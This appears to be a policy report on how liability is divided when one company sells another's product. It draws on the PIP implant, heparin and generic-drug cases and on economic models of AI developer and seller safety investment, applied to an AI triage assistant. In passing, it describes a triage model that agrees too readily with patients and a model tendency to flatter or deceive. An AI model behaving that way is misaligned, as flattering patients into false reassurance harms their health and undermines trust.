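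The policy also covered only harm that occurred in France. A French appeal court held that Allianz had to compensate 29 patients but rejected the claims of two others, whose operations took place in Italy and Canada, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French newspaper for doctors. A German woman with implants sold by Rofil argued that the limit was discriminatory, but in 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's general ban on nationality discrimination did not apply to the clause, according to the European Ombudsman's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case TÜV Rheinland LGA Products*. No EU law at the time required device manufacturers to have liability insurance.

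Rofil had also gone bankrupt, and Timmermans notes that it had no product liability insurance. Patients would have had a good argument that Rofil was liable as a producer because its brand was on the implants, but winning would have brought them little money.

Dutch patients then sued the doctors and hospitals that had treated them. In June 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that a doctor and a hospital were not liable for PIP implants that were faulty because of fraud (Houthoff's *Doctor and hospital not liable for harm* (2020)). According to VBK's summary, the court reasoned, among other things, that the fraud was serious and widespread, that doctors could insure themselves against such losses only to a limited extent, and that they could not recover the money from a bankrupt manufacturer.

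That left TÜV as a defendant, though it had neither made nor sold the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to make advance payments of €3,400 each to 1,700 women. TÜV had paid €5.8 million by the time it won its appeal in 2015, according to the same report. The Cour de cassation later overturned the appeal ruling. In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) announced the first appeal ruling to hold TÜV liable. More than 13,000 women were to receive €3,000 each, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). Two years later, the same court awarded 13 women an average of €16,555 (Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023)).

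The Cour de cassation issued four more rulings in May 2023. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) emphasises that the court quashed all or part of the appeal judgments and sent the case to Lyon, but Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court had definitively confirmed TÜV's liability. The newspaper's account fits the published reasoning better. In one ruling, the court found the appeal judges too lenient because they had required unannounced visits only from September 2006, even though the gel purchases had looked suspicious before then.

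German courts reached the opposite conclusion about the same inspections. By TÜV's count, they dismissed claims in more than 240 decisions, and courts in Belgium, Italy and Spain rejected claims too. TÜV also points out that French criminal courts recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud. That doesn't settle whether TÜV owes compensation, because it could have been both deceived and careless.

The law let a patient with an M-Implant sue the seller, but that right was of little use because the seller and the maker were both bankrupt. The insurance did not apply outside France, and the only remaining defendant was a certifier whose liability depended on which court heard the case.

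### The reforms

The European Commission responded with its *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013). The recommendation created no new legal duties, but it asked notified bodies, which certify devices, to apply the existing ones much more strictly.

A manufacturer could no longer satisfy its certifier by pointing to a supplier's technical file or quality system. It had to hold the full documentation itself and control the quality of the parts and services it bought, however many companies stood between it and the supplier. The Commission reasoned that a supplier that took over these duties would "void the concept of the manufacturer" as the responsible company.

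The Commission also wanted certifiers to send two auditors on an unannounced visit of at least a day, at least once every three years. The auditors could visit an important supplier instead of the manufacturer. If they needed a visa, the manufacturer was to give them an invitation in advance with the dates left blank. Where swapping raw materials could be dangerous, certifiers were to compare how much material a company had bought with how many products it had made, a check that would have exposed PIP in 2004.

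In March 2017 the MHRA applied the Recommendation to British own-brand labellers. The agency renamed them *virtual manufacturers* and gave them until 1 September to obtain the full documentation for every product they sold.

A virtual manufacturer, which sold another company's device under its own name, needed a contract with the original maker. The contract had to require each company to tell the other about safety incidents and allow the certifier to visit the maker unannounced. A virtual manufacturer also could not supply the same device to another virtual manufacturer, which prevented a long chain of companies from renaming a device that none of them made.

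The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made much of this binding. Under Article 10, a manufacturer must have a quality management system and keep its technical documentation up to date. If another company designed or made the device, the manufacturer must name that company when it registers the device. This would make a second brand like M-Implant easier to trace.

Article 10 also requires manufacturers to have enough financial coverage for their potential liability. This only partly fills the gap that left Rofil's patients without compensation. The required coverage depends on the size of the company as well as the risk of the device, so a small firm that takes responsibility for a dangerous product could still have too little.

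Under Article 16, another company takes over the manufacturer's duties if it sells a device under its own name, changes the device's purpose or modifies it in a way that could affect compliance. However, as under the British guidance, a distributor or importer can use its own brand without taking over the duties if the manufacturer agrees and the label names the manufacturer.

In the triage case, the clinic group might therefore be only a distributor under device law but still the assistant's provider under the AI Act, so a different company would be responsible for the assistant under each law.

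### Would the full file have exposed PIP?

Complete documentation would probably not have revealed PIP's fraud to Rofil, because Rofil would have read about NuSil, just as TÜV's auditors did. Such documentation helps a seller that would otherwise not know what it is selling, but it does not help much when the maker lies in it. Purchase records and surprise visits were better suited to catching PIP.

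Fraud much like PIP's can happen in AI. A company that hosts a model can replace it with a cheaper one, and Zhang and colleagues found that some shadow APIs appeared to do this. The seller's file would still describe the original model. A certifier could check for this by comparing the file with the seller's logs and invoices, or by sending test questions to the live product without warning.

A model's tendency to agree with patients is a different problem, because nobody has to lie for it to go unnoticed.

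| Check | PIP's industrial silicone | A triage model that agrees too readily |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the full file | Would miss it, because the file described the approved gel | Finds it only if somebody tested for it and recorded the result |
| Comparing purchases with output | Would find it | Can reveal a substituted model, but not a fault in the right one |
| Testing samples without warning | Would find it if the auditors analysed the gel | Finds it if it is common, but may miss it if it is rare |

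### Can a closed model meet the full-documentation rule?

The original maker can redact trade secrets from the seller's copy of the file, but the MHRA limits this. The maker must justify each redaction and cannot remove details that the certifier needs in that copy to judge whether the device complies. It cannot black out all the algorithms, and the seller must still be able to understand the device and its risks from what remains. The maker also cannot insist on a new confidentiality agreement before giving the certifier the complete version.

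This is a good compromise for an ordinary device because the seller learns what it needs to know, the maker keeps its secrets, and someone independent can see the whole file.

The rule was written for finished devices, but a language model is usually only one component. In the triage case, the contractor could give the hired manufacturer all of its own prompts, filters and test results, but not the laboratory's training records, which the contractor does not have. The certifier would have to decide whether the laboratory was a "crucial supplier", the Commission's term for a company that supplies crucial components or whole devices. If it was, then under the Commission's advice the certifier should not take on the manufacturer without access to the laboratory's premises.

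An AI laboratory with thousands of API customers is unlikely to agree to surprise visits for one small medical contractor. It might agree if many medical companies asked together, or if one certifier could examine the model once for all of them. But each company would still need documentation that it could hold and understand, because a manufacturer can't refer to a supplier's file in place of its own.

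The seller could instead treat the model as a bought-in part. The international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, lets manufacturers use software whose development records they do not have. The manufacturer must identify the exact version, specify what it needs the software to do, and consider the software's known faults. The contractor would then have to show that the assistant works safely with that version of the model, but would not have to explain how the laboratory trained it.

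That is probably the most realistic way to document a closed model, but it works only while the laboratory keeps that version available. A model with published weights is easier to document because the contractor can keep its own copy and decide when to change it.

Access to the complete file might also help less than it does for an implant. A chemist who knows a gel's formula can predict much of how it will behave, but a certifier who had all of a model's weights could not tell from them how often it gives in to a patient who insists he only has indigestion. The certifier would need the laboratory's test results or new tests. The MHRA also expects a virtual manufacturer to sign a statement that it fully understands all the documentation it provides. A seller could honestly sign this about a language model's documentation without being able to predict what the model will do.

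### Today's hired manufacturers

In own-brand labelling, the company that sold a device under its own brand relied on the maker's paperwork. Now the maker can be the one relying on another firm, as when a small software company designs its own product and hires a legal manufacturer to handle the paperwork.

Johner Institute offers to fill gaps in a client's existing documentation and to apply its own established quality system, so the client does not need to employ regulatory staff. Med-Tech News reports that ADHOCON also covers cybersecurity and clinical requirements. These descriptions come from companies that want customers, so they are evidence of what the firms offer but not of how well they do it.

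Such a firm may well improve safety. A start-up with five programmers may never have investigated a medical incident, while a specialist has probably seen many. A firm that writes the technical file itself should also understand the device much better than an own-brand labeller that has only a summary.

But the hired manufacturer depends on its client for information about the software. If the client changes the system prompt without telling the manufacturer, even a complete and carefully written file may describe an earlier version of the product.

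Neither service description explains who can stop a release. Legally, the hired firm should be able to, as the legal manufacturer. *Legal Manufacturer*, an explanation from another service provider, GBA Group, says the legal manufacturer is responsible for releasing the device to the market even when another company produces it. The hired firm also signs the declaration that the device complies with the law, so it can refuse to sign.

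The hired manufacturer's practical power depends on whether it controls changes to the software. A factory cannot easily ship a changed implant without somebody noticing, but the contractor can update an app on its own servers in minutes, and the laboratory can change the model without asking the contractor or the hired manufacturer. A hired manufacturer that wanted real control could insist on a fixed version of the model and require that one of its own staff approve every update in the contractor's release system before it reached patients. Either requirement would be better evidence of responsibility than the manufacturer's name on the label.

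A fixed monthly fee like ADHOCON's could also discourage caution, because the hired firm has to pay for every extra investigation itself. It may also lose the client if it blocks a release. Johner Institute promises clients in its service description that their devices "will pass audits with flying colors", which is a strange promise for a manufacturer to make before it has seen the device. Expecting to pay for accidents gives a hired manufacturer a reason to resist this pressure, but only if the payments would come out of its own money or raise its future insurance premiums.

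### A certified device with a language model inside

A device that uses a language model can pass certification. In April 2025, the German engineering association VDE (2025) announced that a notified body had certified Prof. Valmed, a tool that helps medical professionals make decisions. VDE called it the first AI-supported product of its kind to be certified in risk class IIb, the second highest of the EU's four main classes. VDE's health experts had worked closely with the company on the approval, so VDE was partly reporting on its own work.

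Prof. Valmed uses its language model to search a database of validated medical sources and gives references with its answers, according to heise online's *Clinical co-pilot receives first approval for Class IIb medical device*. This design makes the model easier to certify because the manufacturer does not have to show that the model can answer medical questions correctly without those sources. The manufacturer can choose the sources and test whether the answers match them, and a doctor who doubts an answer can look up the reference.

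The triage assistant would be harder to certify on the same basis. Its users are patients, who may not be able to tell whether a guideline applies to them, and no doctor checks the answer before the patient acts on it.

Manufacturers do not have to publish their technical files, and the certificate does not show how Prof. Valmed's file deals with the language model. Other companies would benefit from knowing how the notified body assessed the model, what would happen if the model changed, and how much information its developer had to provide. If notified bodies published even a short summary of these points, the next company could ask a model developer for the same terms. Currently, each small company has to negotiate without knowing what a developer has already agreed to with others.

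### How the United States divides the roles

US device law has no exact equivalent of the hired legal manufacturer, because it assigns duties mainly according to the work a company does. A *specification developer* designs and sells a device that another company makes for it. It has a manufacturer's duties even if it owns no factory. A *contract manufacturer* makes the device to another company's specifications and must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) too. A *private-label distributor* sells another company's finished device under its own name. If it does nothing else, it generally does not become the manufacturer, but the label must show the relationship with a phrase such as "Distributed by" or "Manufactured for".

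In the triage case, the contractor would have the main duties because it designed the assistant. The clinic group could put its brand on the product as a private-label distributor. If the contractor hired a firm only to prepare the compliance papers, that firm would normally be a consultant, and the contractor would remain responsible.

This keeps accountability closer to technical control than the EU's approach does, since the contractor can at least change the prompt and the filters. But small companies cannot hand over the whole role to a specialist, and patients may be worse off if the designer has less money or experience than the firm it would have hired.

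The FDA also lets a supplier submit confidential information about a component directly to the agency in a *master file*, which device companies can refer to with the supplier's permission but without seeing it. A laboratory could in principle submit its training records and safety tests once and let hundreds of medical companies rely on them, but it would have to volunteer. The FDA's quality system rules do not apply to companies that only make components, so a laboratory that supplies a general-purpose model to the contractor has no duty under them to investigate why the model agreed with the man about his indigestion.

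## How do medicines keep a licence holder responsible for work it contracts out?

A company can sell a medicine in the EU without owning a factory, but it needs a licence for that medicine, called a *marketing authorisation*. The company with the licence, the *marketing authorisation holder*, may pay other companies to make the active ingredient, press the tablets, test them and pack them, but it still answers to the authorities for the product. The United States has a similar arrangement. The FDA approves a company's application to sell a medicine, and that company, which FDA guidance calls the *owner*, may hire *contract facilities* to do the work.

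This could leave the licence holder with as little control over the factory as the clinic group has over the laboratory's model. Medicines law is meant to prevent that by giving the holder power over the factory and making the factory answerable to the regulator as well.

### Contracts, audits and signatures

The licence application describes how and where the medicine is made and which tests it must pass. The factory therefore follows the holder's specifications, and important changes need the regulator's approval.

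The two companies divide the work in a *quality agreement*. EU manufacturing rules require a written contract that lets the licence holder audit the factory, and they bar the factory from subcontracting without the holder's consent. American regulations do not explicitly require a written agreement, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Quality Agreement Guidance*, but the FDA recommends one. FDA's *Contract Manufacturing Arrangements for Drugs* (2016) advises the companies to settle who tests the ingredients, who investigates faults and which changes need the product owner's approval. A factory often works for several owners, so the agreement should also cover what the factory tells each owner about problems that inspectors find. Prices and limits on liability belong in a separate contract.

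The agreement cannot transfer anyone's legal duties. The factory must approve or reject what it makes, and the owner must then decide for itself whether to release it. In one of the FDA's hypothetical cases, an agreement makes the owner responsible for maintaining the factory's equipment. The owner neglects it and seals leak, but the factory keeps making an injectable drug. Both companies appear to have broken the law. In another case, the factory finds that its powder is separating and asks to redesign the process. The owner refuses, and the factory keeps using the flawed process. The refusal doesn't excuse the factory, because it could have stopped production.

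If AI law worked this way, the contractor could not excuse a dangerous triage assistant by saying the laboratory had refused to retrain the model, and would have to stop selling the assistant. The laboratory would also break the law if it kept supplying a model it knew to be unsafe for that use.

The guidance does not treat a supermarket as an owner if it buys finished medicines to sell as a store brand. The name on the box therefore matters less under the guidance than under the apparent-manufacturer rule in product liability.

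The EU also requires an individual, called a *Qualified Person*, to certify that each batch complies with the law and the licence before it goes on sale. This is usually a pharmacist, chemist or other scientist with practical experience of drug manufacturing. The Qualified Person works for the manufacturer or importer, which need not be the licence holder, and can rely on other people's tests and audits. But they can lose the right to certify if they neglect their duties, which gives them a personal reason to refuse a bad batch. The United States has no such role and relies on each company's quality department.

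EU medicines law requires approval for every batch, whereas a hired legal manufacturer would have to negotiate similar approval for every software update.

### Side effects and inspections

The licence holder's responsibility continues after the sale. In the EU, it must put another qualified person in charge of monitoring side effects. GAO's *Response to Heparin Contamination Helped Protect Public Health* (2010), a report by Congress's audit agency, explains that in the United States manufacturers generally have to pass on the reports they receive to the FDA, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Reports about one medicine therefore reach one authority even if several factories made it.

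Regulators also inspect contract factories directly, including those abroad, which matters because a factory that deceives its customer may deceive the customer's auditors too. But this check depends on inspections taking place. *Professors Say the FDA Should Resume Rate of Inspections*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business, reports that at the end of 2022 the FDA was still making 79% fewer foreign inspections than before the pandemic. The same research found that factories tended to comply less well as the time since their last inspection grew, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. *FDA's drug quality report notes 'significant' uptick in inspections since pandemic* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that inspections have since increased significantly, but the FDA has 4,619 sites on its list.

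### Contaminated heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner that patients receive during dialysis and heart surgery. Most of it starts in Chinese workshops that process pig intestines. Dealers called consolidators combine the workshops' output and sell it to a factory that refines it into the active ingredient.

Baxter, an American company, had FDA approval for its heparin and supplied about half of the US market. In 2004 it applied to switch from an ingredient plant in Wisconsin to a new one in Changzhou, China. Its supplier, Scientific Protein Laboratories, owned the Wisconsin plant and was a partner in the Chinese one, Changzhou SPL.

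In late 2007, dialysis patients in the United States began to have severe allergic reactions to the drug heparin. Somebody in China had diluted the raw heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a synthetic substance that behaves like heparin in standard tests. The substitute cost about $20 a kilogram to make, against $2,000 for raw heparin, according to the Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Staff Testimony* (2008), prepared for a hearing in the US House of Representatives.

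The number of deaths is uncertain because many patients were already very ill. The Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations associated at least 81 deaths with the contaminated drug. The FDA examined 68 deaths reported in the first three months of 2008 and judged that the contaminant probably caused three and possibly caused six, according to Pew Charitable Trusts (2011). GAO concluded that the FDA could not firmly link any individual death to the contamination.

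Almost every safeguard failed before the reactions began:

- **Audit.** Baxter bought from the Changzhou plant for about three years before auditing it, and relied until then on another company's assessment. It finally audited the plant in September 2007 and closed the audit satisfactorily the following February. That same month, FDA inspectors found that the plant could not show that its process removed impurities and had no adequate system for checking its suppliers.
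- **Inspection.** The FDA approved the plant in 2004 without visiting it. An employee had picked "Changzhou Pharmaceutical" from a computer menu instead of "Changzhou SPL Pharmaceutical", and the FDA had already inspected the first of these.
- **Testing.** The official heparin tests dated from the 1950s and missed the contaminant. Baxter's additional tests missed it too.
- **Tracing the supply.** When Baxter sent investigators up the supply chain in 2008, workshops and consolidators would not let them in. Two consolidators also refused the FDA full access.

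An inspection in 2004 could not have found a contaminant that arrived years later. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, testified that inspecting the Changzhou plant would not have prevented the problem, since contaminated heparin also came from other suppliers (BioPharm International). She was defending her agency, but the subcommittee's staff agreed that an early inspection would have missed the contaminant. They thought it might have exposed other weaknesses, such as the plant's failure to register with China's drug regulator.

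The price of heparin was a better clue. A pig disease had reduced Chinese herds, and the price more than doubled between May and November 2007. An attentive buyer might have wondered how its suppliers were still filling their orders, much as PIP's silicone purchases could have alerted its auditors.

Side-effect reporting worked much better. Baxter recalled nine lots on 17 January 2008, 13 days after the FDA first heard of the reactions. By 6 March the FDA had published tests that could detect contaminated heparin. The agency had to delay a wider recall until it was sure that Baxter's main competitor could supply enough heparin, because patients could also die without the drug. A regulator might face the same problem with a faulty AI model if hospitals depended on it and had no replacement.

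Baxter could not escape liability by blaming its suppliers. *Jury Finds Against Baxter In Chinese Heparin Suit* (Hawkins, 2011) reported that in June 2011 an Illinois jury awarded $625,000 to the estate of a man who had received the company's heparin. The ingredient supplier was a co-defendant, according to Securing Industry's *Baxter loses first heparin lawsuit*. Nobody has identified the people who added the contaminant, who could have made between $1 million and $3 million, by one industry insider's estimate in Pew Charitable Trusts' *Why is the Heparin Case Study Important?* (2012).

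### What changed after heparin

New official tests for heparin came into force in June 2008. The FDA had not inspected any Chinese heparin firms in the 20 months before the crisis, but it inspected 11 over the next two years. By June 2010 it had also tested 141 samples of imported heparin and found the contaminant in three, including one after the crisis was thought to be over.

The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 dealt with several weaknesses the case had exposed. As the FDA summarises it, good manufacturing practice now expressly includes managing the risks of raw materials, so a company has to look beyond its immediate supplier. Each factory has a unique identifier, which should make it harder to confuse two plants in Changzhou. Anyone who knowingly adulterates a drug in a way that is likely to kill or seriously harm people can go to prison for up to 20 years.

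The rule on refused inspections may be the most useful change for AI. If a factory refuses or delays an inspection, the law treats its drugs as adulterated, and nobody can lawfully sell them in the United States. A factory in China would lose its American customers by keeping inspectors out, so the inspectors don't need to force their way in. A similar rule for medical AI would ban the sale of a product if its model's developer refused to let the regulator examine the model. But the developer might give up the medical market if that market was a small part of its business.

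### Does contract manufacturing make medicines worse?

Contract factories seem to carry somewhat more risk, mainly when they are inexperienced. Gray, Roth and Tomlin, in *Contract manufacturing and quality risk*, used FDA inspection data to compare how well 152 drug plants followed required procedures. They found moderate evidence that contract plants did worse on average than plants making their own company's products. The evidence was strong among plants with little production experience, but the gap shrank as contract plants gained experience. More intensive regulation also seemed to improve contract plants more than in-house ones.

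This last finding supports regulating the contractor directly instead of relying on its customer. But it measures compliance with procedures, and a plant with untidy records may still make safe drugs.

Warning letters are weaker evidence. The Gold Sheet's *FDA warns more contract manufacturers* quotes an official who described "a huge growth" in FDA warning letters to contract sites, while letters to the companies that hired them had not increased. The official did not think biased inspections explained this, because the FDA's system for choosing sites did not single out contractors. But contractors may have been doing more of the work, which would produce more letters even if their standards had not changed. The figures still suggest that when something goes wrong at a contract factory, the FDA is more likely to write to the factory than to its customer.

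Other studies compare countries. A 2025 study found 54% more serious adverse events with mature generic drugs made in India than with American equivalents, after allowing for factors such as sales volume (Becker's Hospital Review's *Generic drugs from India linked to more severe adverse events*). But when the FDA bought and tested difficult-to-make drugs, some generics from US plants were no more consistent than those from India and the rest of Asia (*Quality Testing of Difficult-to-Make Prescription Pharmaceutical Products Marketed in the US*). Neither result isolates the effect of contracting out, since an Indian plant may belong to the company whose drugs it makes.

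Ball (2025), a co-author of the study of Indian generics, told a US Senate committee that researchers had neglected drug quality largely because they could not find out where a drug was made. Anyone comparing accident rates between AI models would have the same trouble, because many products do not identify the model they use.

### China separates the licence from the factory

China used to grant drug licences only to companies that had their own factories. A laboratory that invented a medicine had to build a factory or sell the invention to someone who had one. In 2016 China began a pilot in ten provinces and cities that let research institutions and individual researchers hold a licence and hire a factory. They first had to provide a guarantee or insurance, so that they could pay for harm even without owning a factory.

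China's revised Drug Administration Law extended the licence-holder system nationwide in December 2019. The licence holder is responsible for the medicine from research to side-effect monitoring. It must sign a quality agreement with the factory, which needs its own production licence. An injured patient can claim from either company, and whichever receives the claim must pay first and recover the money from the other later. A foreign licence holder must appoint a Chinese company that shares its liability.

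It is hard to tell how the 2016 reform affected drug quality, because China was also tightening its checks on clinical trial data and making generic manufacturers prove that their products matched the originals. The old system of in-house manufacturing did not guarantee quality either. In 2018 regulators found that Changsheng, a vaccine company with its own factory, had falsified production records for its rabies vaccine.

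Inspections were also few when the new law came in. *Key person ethical decision-making and substandard drugs rejection intentions* reports that China's national regulator made 234 on-site inspections in 2018, roughly one for every 30 of the country's 7,000 or so registered manufacturers. With so few inspections, a licence holder's own audits matter a great deal, but a research institute that has never run a factory may not do them well.

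### Who answers for a label that one company writes and another must copy?

American courts have had to decide what happens when the company that sells a medicine cannot change its warnings. A generic drug must usually have the same label as the brand-name drug. The brand-name company can strengthen its warnings, but the generic manufacturer has to wait for the change and then copy it.

The two women who sued in *PLIVA v Mensing* (2011) had developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years. They claimed that the manufacturers should have given a stronger warning. The US Supreme Court rejected the claims by five votes to four. State law might have required a stronger warning, but federal law prohibited the manufacturers from adding one on their own, so they could not obey both. The women argued that the manufacturers could at least have asked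 the FDA for a new label. The majority thought this was not enough, because the FDA would have decided whether to change the label.

The ruling is fair to the manufacturers but bad for patients. Two years earlier, the court had allowed a similar claim against a brand-name company, so a patient's right to sue could depend on which version the pharmacist handed over. The ruling also leaves the company selling most of the pills with little financial reason to look for new dangers.

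In *T.H. v Novartis* (2017), the California Supreme Court let twins sue Novartis over a drug that another company had made. Their mother had taken a generic version of the asthma drug terbutaline in 2007, while pregnant, to prevent early labour. The twins claimed that it had damaged their developing brains and that Novartis, which used to sell the brand-name version, had failed to warn of the risk. The court allowed the claim because Novartis had controlled the brand-name label and could foresee that generic manufacturers would copy it, including any omissions.

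Both courts tied liability to control of the label. Under *Mensing*, a patient loses her claim against the seller, but under *T.H.* she has a claim against a company that did not sell her the drug. Together, the rulings make the company that could have improved a bad warning liable for it.

*T.H.* also extended liability further than control alone would justify. Novartis had sold its rights to the drug in 2001, six years before the woman took it. By four votes to three, the court held that the sale did not end Novartis's responsibility for warnings it should have added before then. The ruling discourages companies from selling dangerous products to escape liability, but it leaves a former owner liable for a label it can no longer correct. Many courts in other states have refused to hold brand-name companies liable for generics at all, partly because those companies earn nothing from the sales.

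Like a generic manufacturer, the triage contractor sells a product whose most important part it cannot change. It could not rely on *Mensing*, though, because it is bound by a contract it chose to sign rather than by federal law. *T.H.* fits published weights rather well. If a developer publishes a model with a dangerous tendency and another company hosts an exact copy, the developer can foresee the harm even if it earns nothing from the host. The argument weakens once the host alters the weights, because a generic manufacturer cannot alter its label.

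### Why a model is harder to certify than a batch

A licence holder can write down what a tablet should contain, and a laboratory can check a sample against that *specification*. Samples can miss bad tablets, so regulators also control the manufacturing process. Together, these checks catch most ordinary mistakes.

Even a drug's specification can be incomplete. Contaminated batches of heparin passed their tests because nobody had thought to test for the contaminant. Once chemists had identified it, they could test every new batch for it, and a clean result meant the same thing in every hospital.

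No specification covers all of a model's behaviour. The contractor can require the assistant to send patients with chest pain to hospital, and test it on several hundred descriptions of chest pain. A patient may still describe the pain in a way nobody tested, or mention it after ten minutes of conversation about his diet. Passing those tests is also little evidence of how the assistant would handle a stroke. Controlling how a model is trained helps less than controlling how a medicine is made, because engineers cannot yet reliably predict a model's behaviour from its training.

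A drug's licence holder normally knows how to make the drug and teaches the factory, which it can replace if necessary. The contractor, by contrast, buys a finished AI model from a laboratory that knows far more about it and has thousands of other customers. A quality agreement between them could require notice of updates and a right to reject them, but the contractor could not specify how to make the model. Regulators could copy the audits, signatures and inspections fairly easily, but it would be much harder to give the contractor the knowledge that makes a drug company's approval of a batch meaningful.

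## In theory, does dividing liability from control reduce spending on safety?

The triage contractor cannot retrain the model, but it can pay the laboratory to do so. If the two companies bargain freely, safety may be the same whichever of them is liable for accidents.

Suppose the laboratory could spend €30,000 on training that would reduce the assistant's expected accident costs by €50,000. If the laboratory is liable, it does the training and gains €20,000. If the contractor is liable, it should be willing to pay up to €50,000 more for the safer model. The laboratory does the training and charges €40,000 for it, so each company gains €10,000. The laboratory does the training under either liability rule, but the rule affects who pays for it.

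In papers by Newman and Wright (1990) and Segerson and Tietenberg (1992), a regulator fines both a company and somebody the company has hired. Only the total fine matters, because the two can undo any division of it through what they pay each other. Economists call this the *Equivalence Principle*, which Pommey (2026) traces to these papers in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*.

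### Splitting a liability and adding to it

In Tsoy's main model, only the sellers pay for accidents. An appendix adds liability for the developer in the case where it charges sellers by the token (a small piece of text), as developers usually do.

If the regulator only moves part of the existing liability from the sellers to the developer, safety investment and profits stay the same. The developer raises its fees to cover its new costs, and the sellers can afford this because their own accident costs fall by the same amount. Tsoy assumes here that the companies bargain over the seller's safety work as well as the fee, since a liable developer would want its customers to do a minimum amount of it. A developer with thousands of customers on standard terms could demand this minimum, but would struggle to check that they met it.

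Adding new liability is different, because it can raise or lower safety investment. The direction depends on the product

(1 − a − w) × b

where 1 is the most any customer would pay for the seller's product, w is the cost of running the model, a is the cost that would remain even with perfect safety training, and b is the accident cost that training can reduce. New liability for the developer adds to b, which makes training more worthwhile. It may also add to a, which makes the whole business less profitable and leaves less reason to invest in it.

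Suppose the first factor is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so the product is 0.010. If new liability raises b to 0.03 and leaves a unchanged, the product rises to 0.015 and the companies invest more. If it also adds 0.2 to a, the product falls to 0.3 × 0.03 = 0.009 and they invest less than before. Making a laboratory pay for accidents that better training would have prevented therefore encourages training, while making it pay for accidents that nobody could have prevented mostly shrinks the market. The EU directive's defence for defects that nobody could have discovered helps by removing some of the liability for unpreventable accidents.

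### Why the developer invests too little

Even when the division of liability is harmless, the developer in Tsoy's model usually does less safety training than would be best for the industry. The developer trains first. It then negotiates a fee with each seller, the sellers do their own safety training, and finally they compete for customers. A seller's cost for each unit it sells is

c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

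where n is the number of safety examples the developer trains on, k is the number the seller adds, and β measures how quickly more examples reduce accidents. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the developer's examples transfer to the seller's product. If ρ is 0.5, then 10,000 of the developer's examples are worth as much to a seller as 100 of its own. But the developer's examples help every seller at once.

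The developer's bargaining power, φ, is the share it gets of the gain from each deal. Suppose sellers pay subscription fees, meaning the model's running costs plus a fixed sum, and do some safety training themselves. Then

developer's investment = (m × φ × ρ × λ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

industry's best level = (m × ρ × λ/λₚ)^(1/(1 − ρ))

where m is the number of sellers, and λ and λₚ are what a training example costs a seller and the developer. Dividing the first by the second leaves φ^(1/(1 − ρ)). If φ and ρ are both 0.5, this is 0.5² = 1/4, so the developer does only a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry.

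The developer pays for all of its training but receives only half of what the training saves the sellers. The sellers would gain by jointly paying for more training, but each negotiates separately, after the developer has decided how much to do.

With 20 sellers and equal training costs, the industry would do best if the developer used 100 examples, but the developer uses 25. Those 25 are worth 5 of a seller's own examples to each seller, and 100 would have been worth 10. If each seller wants the equivalent of 12 of its own examples, it must add 7 instead of 2. The finished products are equally safe either way, but the industry pays for 165 examples (25 + 20 × 7) instead of 140 (100 + 20 × 2).

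So in this range, the developer's underinvestment wastes money without making the products less safe, as long as sellers can do the work the developer skipped. The contractor can collect more triage conversations, but it may be unable to train out a tendency to flatter or deceive, and if nobody downstream can, the products are less safe.

Per-token fees increase the shortfall, because a seller that pays more per token uses the model less. With 20 sellers whose products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the developer reaches about 15% of the industry's best level under Tsoy's formula.

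In Tsoy's sketch of a market with several developers, competition between them lowers fees but leaves safety investment unchanged. A seller that can threaten to switch developers keeps more of the total gain, but the threat does not change how much extra training would add to that gain. Competition between *sellers* does tend to increase their own safety spending, partly because a seller with lower accident costs can take customers from its rivals.

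### A weak safety rule can backfire

Regulators can also require a minimum level of safety without waiting for accidents. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a low minimum that applies only to the seller can make a product less safe.

In their model, the developer brings the technology to some level of safety and the seller can then raise it. A safer product earns more, and the two companies divide the revenue in shares they agreed before either began work. If all the cost and revenue figures are 1 and the shares are equal, the payoffs are

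developer's payoff = ½ × product's safety − (developer's part)²

seller's payoff = ½ × product's safety − (seller's part)²

Because each company's cost is the square of its contribution, each further improvement costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company contributes 0.25, the point at which a little more safety would cost it as much as its half of the extra revenue. Together, the two contributions bring the product's safety to 0.5.

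Now suppose the law requires the seller's product to reach 0.49. Although the companies already do better than that, the rule lets the developer contribute nothing. The seller must then do all the work or leave the market, and it stays because it earns slightly more than zero. Without the rule, a developer that contributed nothing would have had a product at 0.25 and a payoff of only 0.125.

| Rule | Developer's part | Seller's part | Product's safety | Developer's payoff | Seller's payoff |
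|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Seller must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.2450 | 0.0049 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and the product 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |

With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe. The fall from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but the lowest minimums in that range cut safety by almost a quarter.

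The developer's contribution falls to zero here because the shares stay equal. In the paper's own example, the companies choose their shares after the regulator announces the rule. The developer then takes about 88% of the revenue and contributes 0.245, and the seller is left with nothing. The product still stops at 0.49. Laufer and colleagues also prove that for any split that gives both companies part of the revenue, some weak minimum will backfire.

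Strong minimums on both companies work much better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have achieved this with a promise, because once the developer had contributed 0.5, the seller would have gained by adding only 0.25, and the developer would have expected that. The law assures each company that the other will contribute its share, and both would be willing to pay for that assurance.

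Laufer and colleagues also ran 49,686 simulated games in which the companies chose both how capable and how safe to make the product. Weak rules aimed mainly at the seller backfired in these games too, and the rules that helped both companies made roughly equal demands on each.

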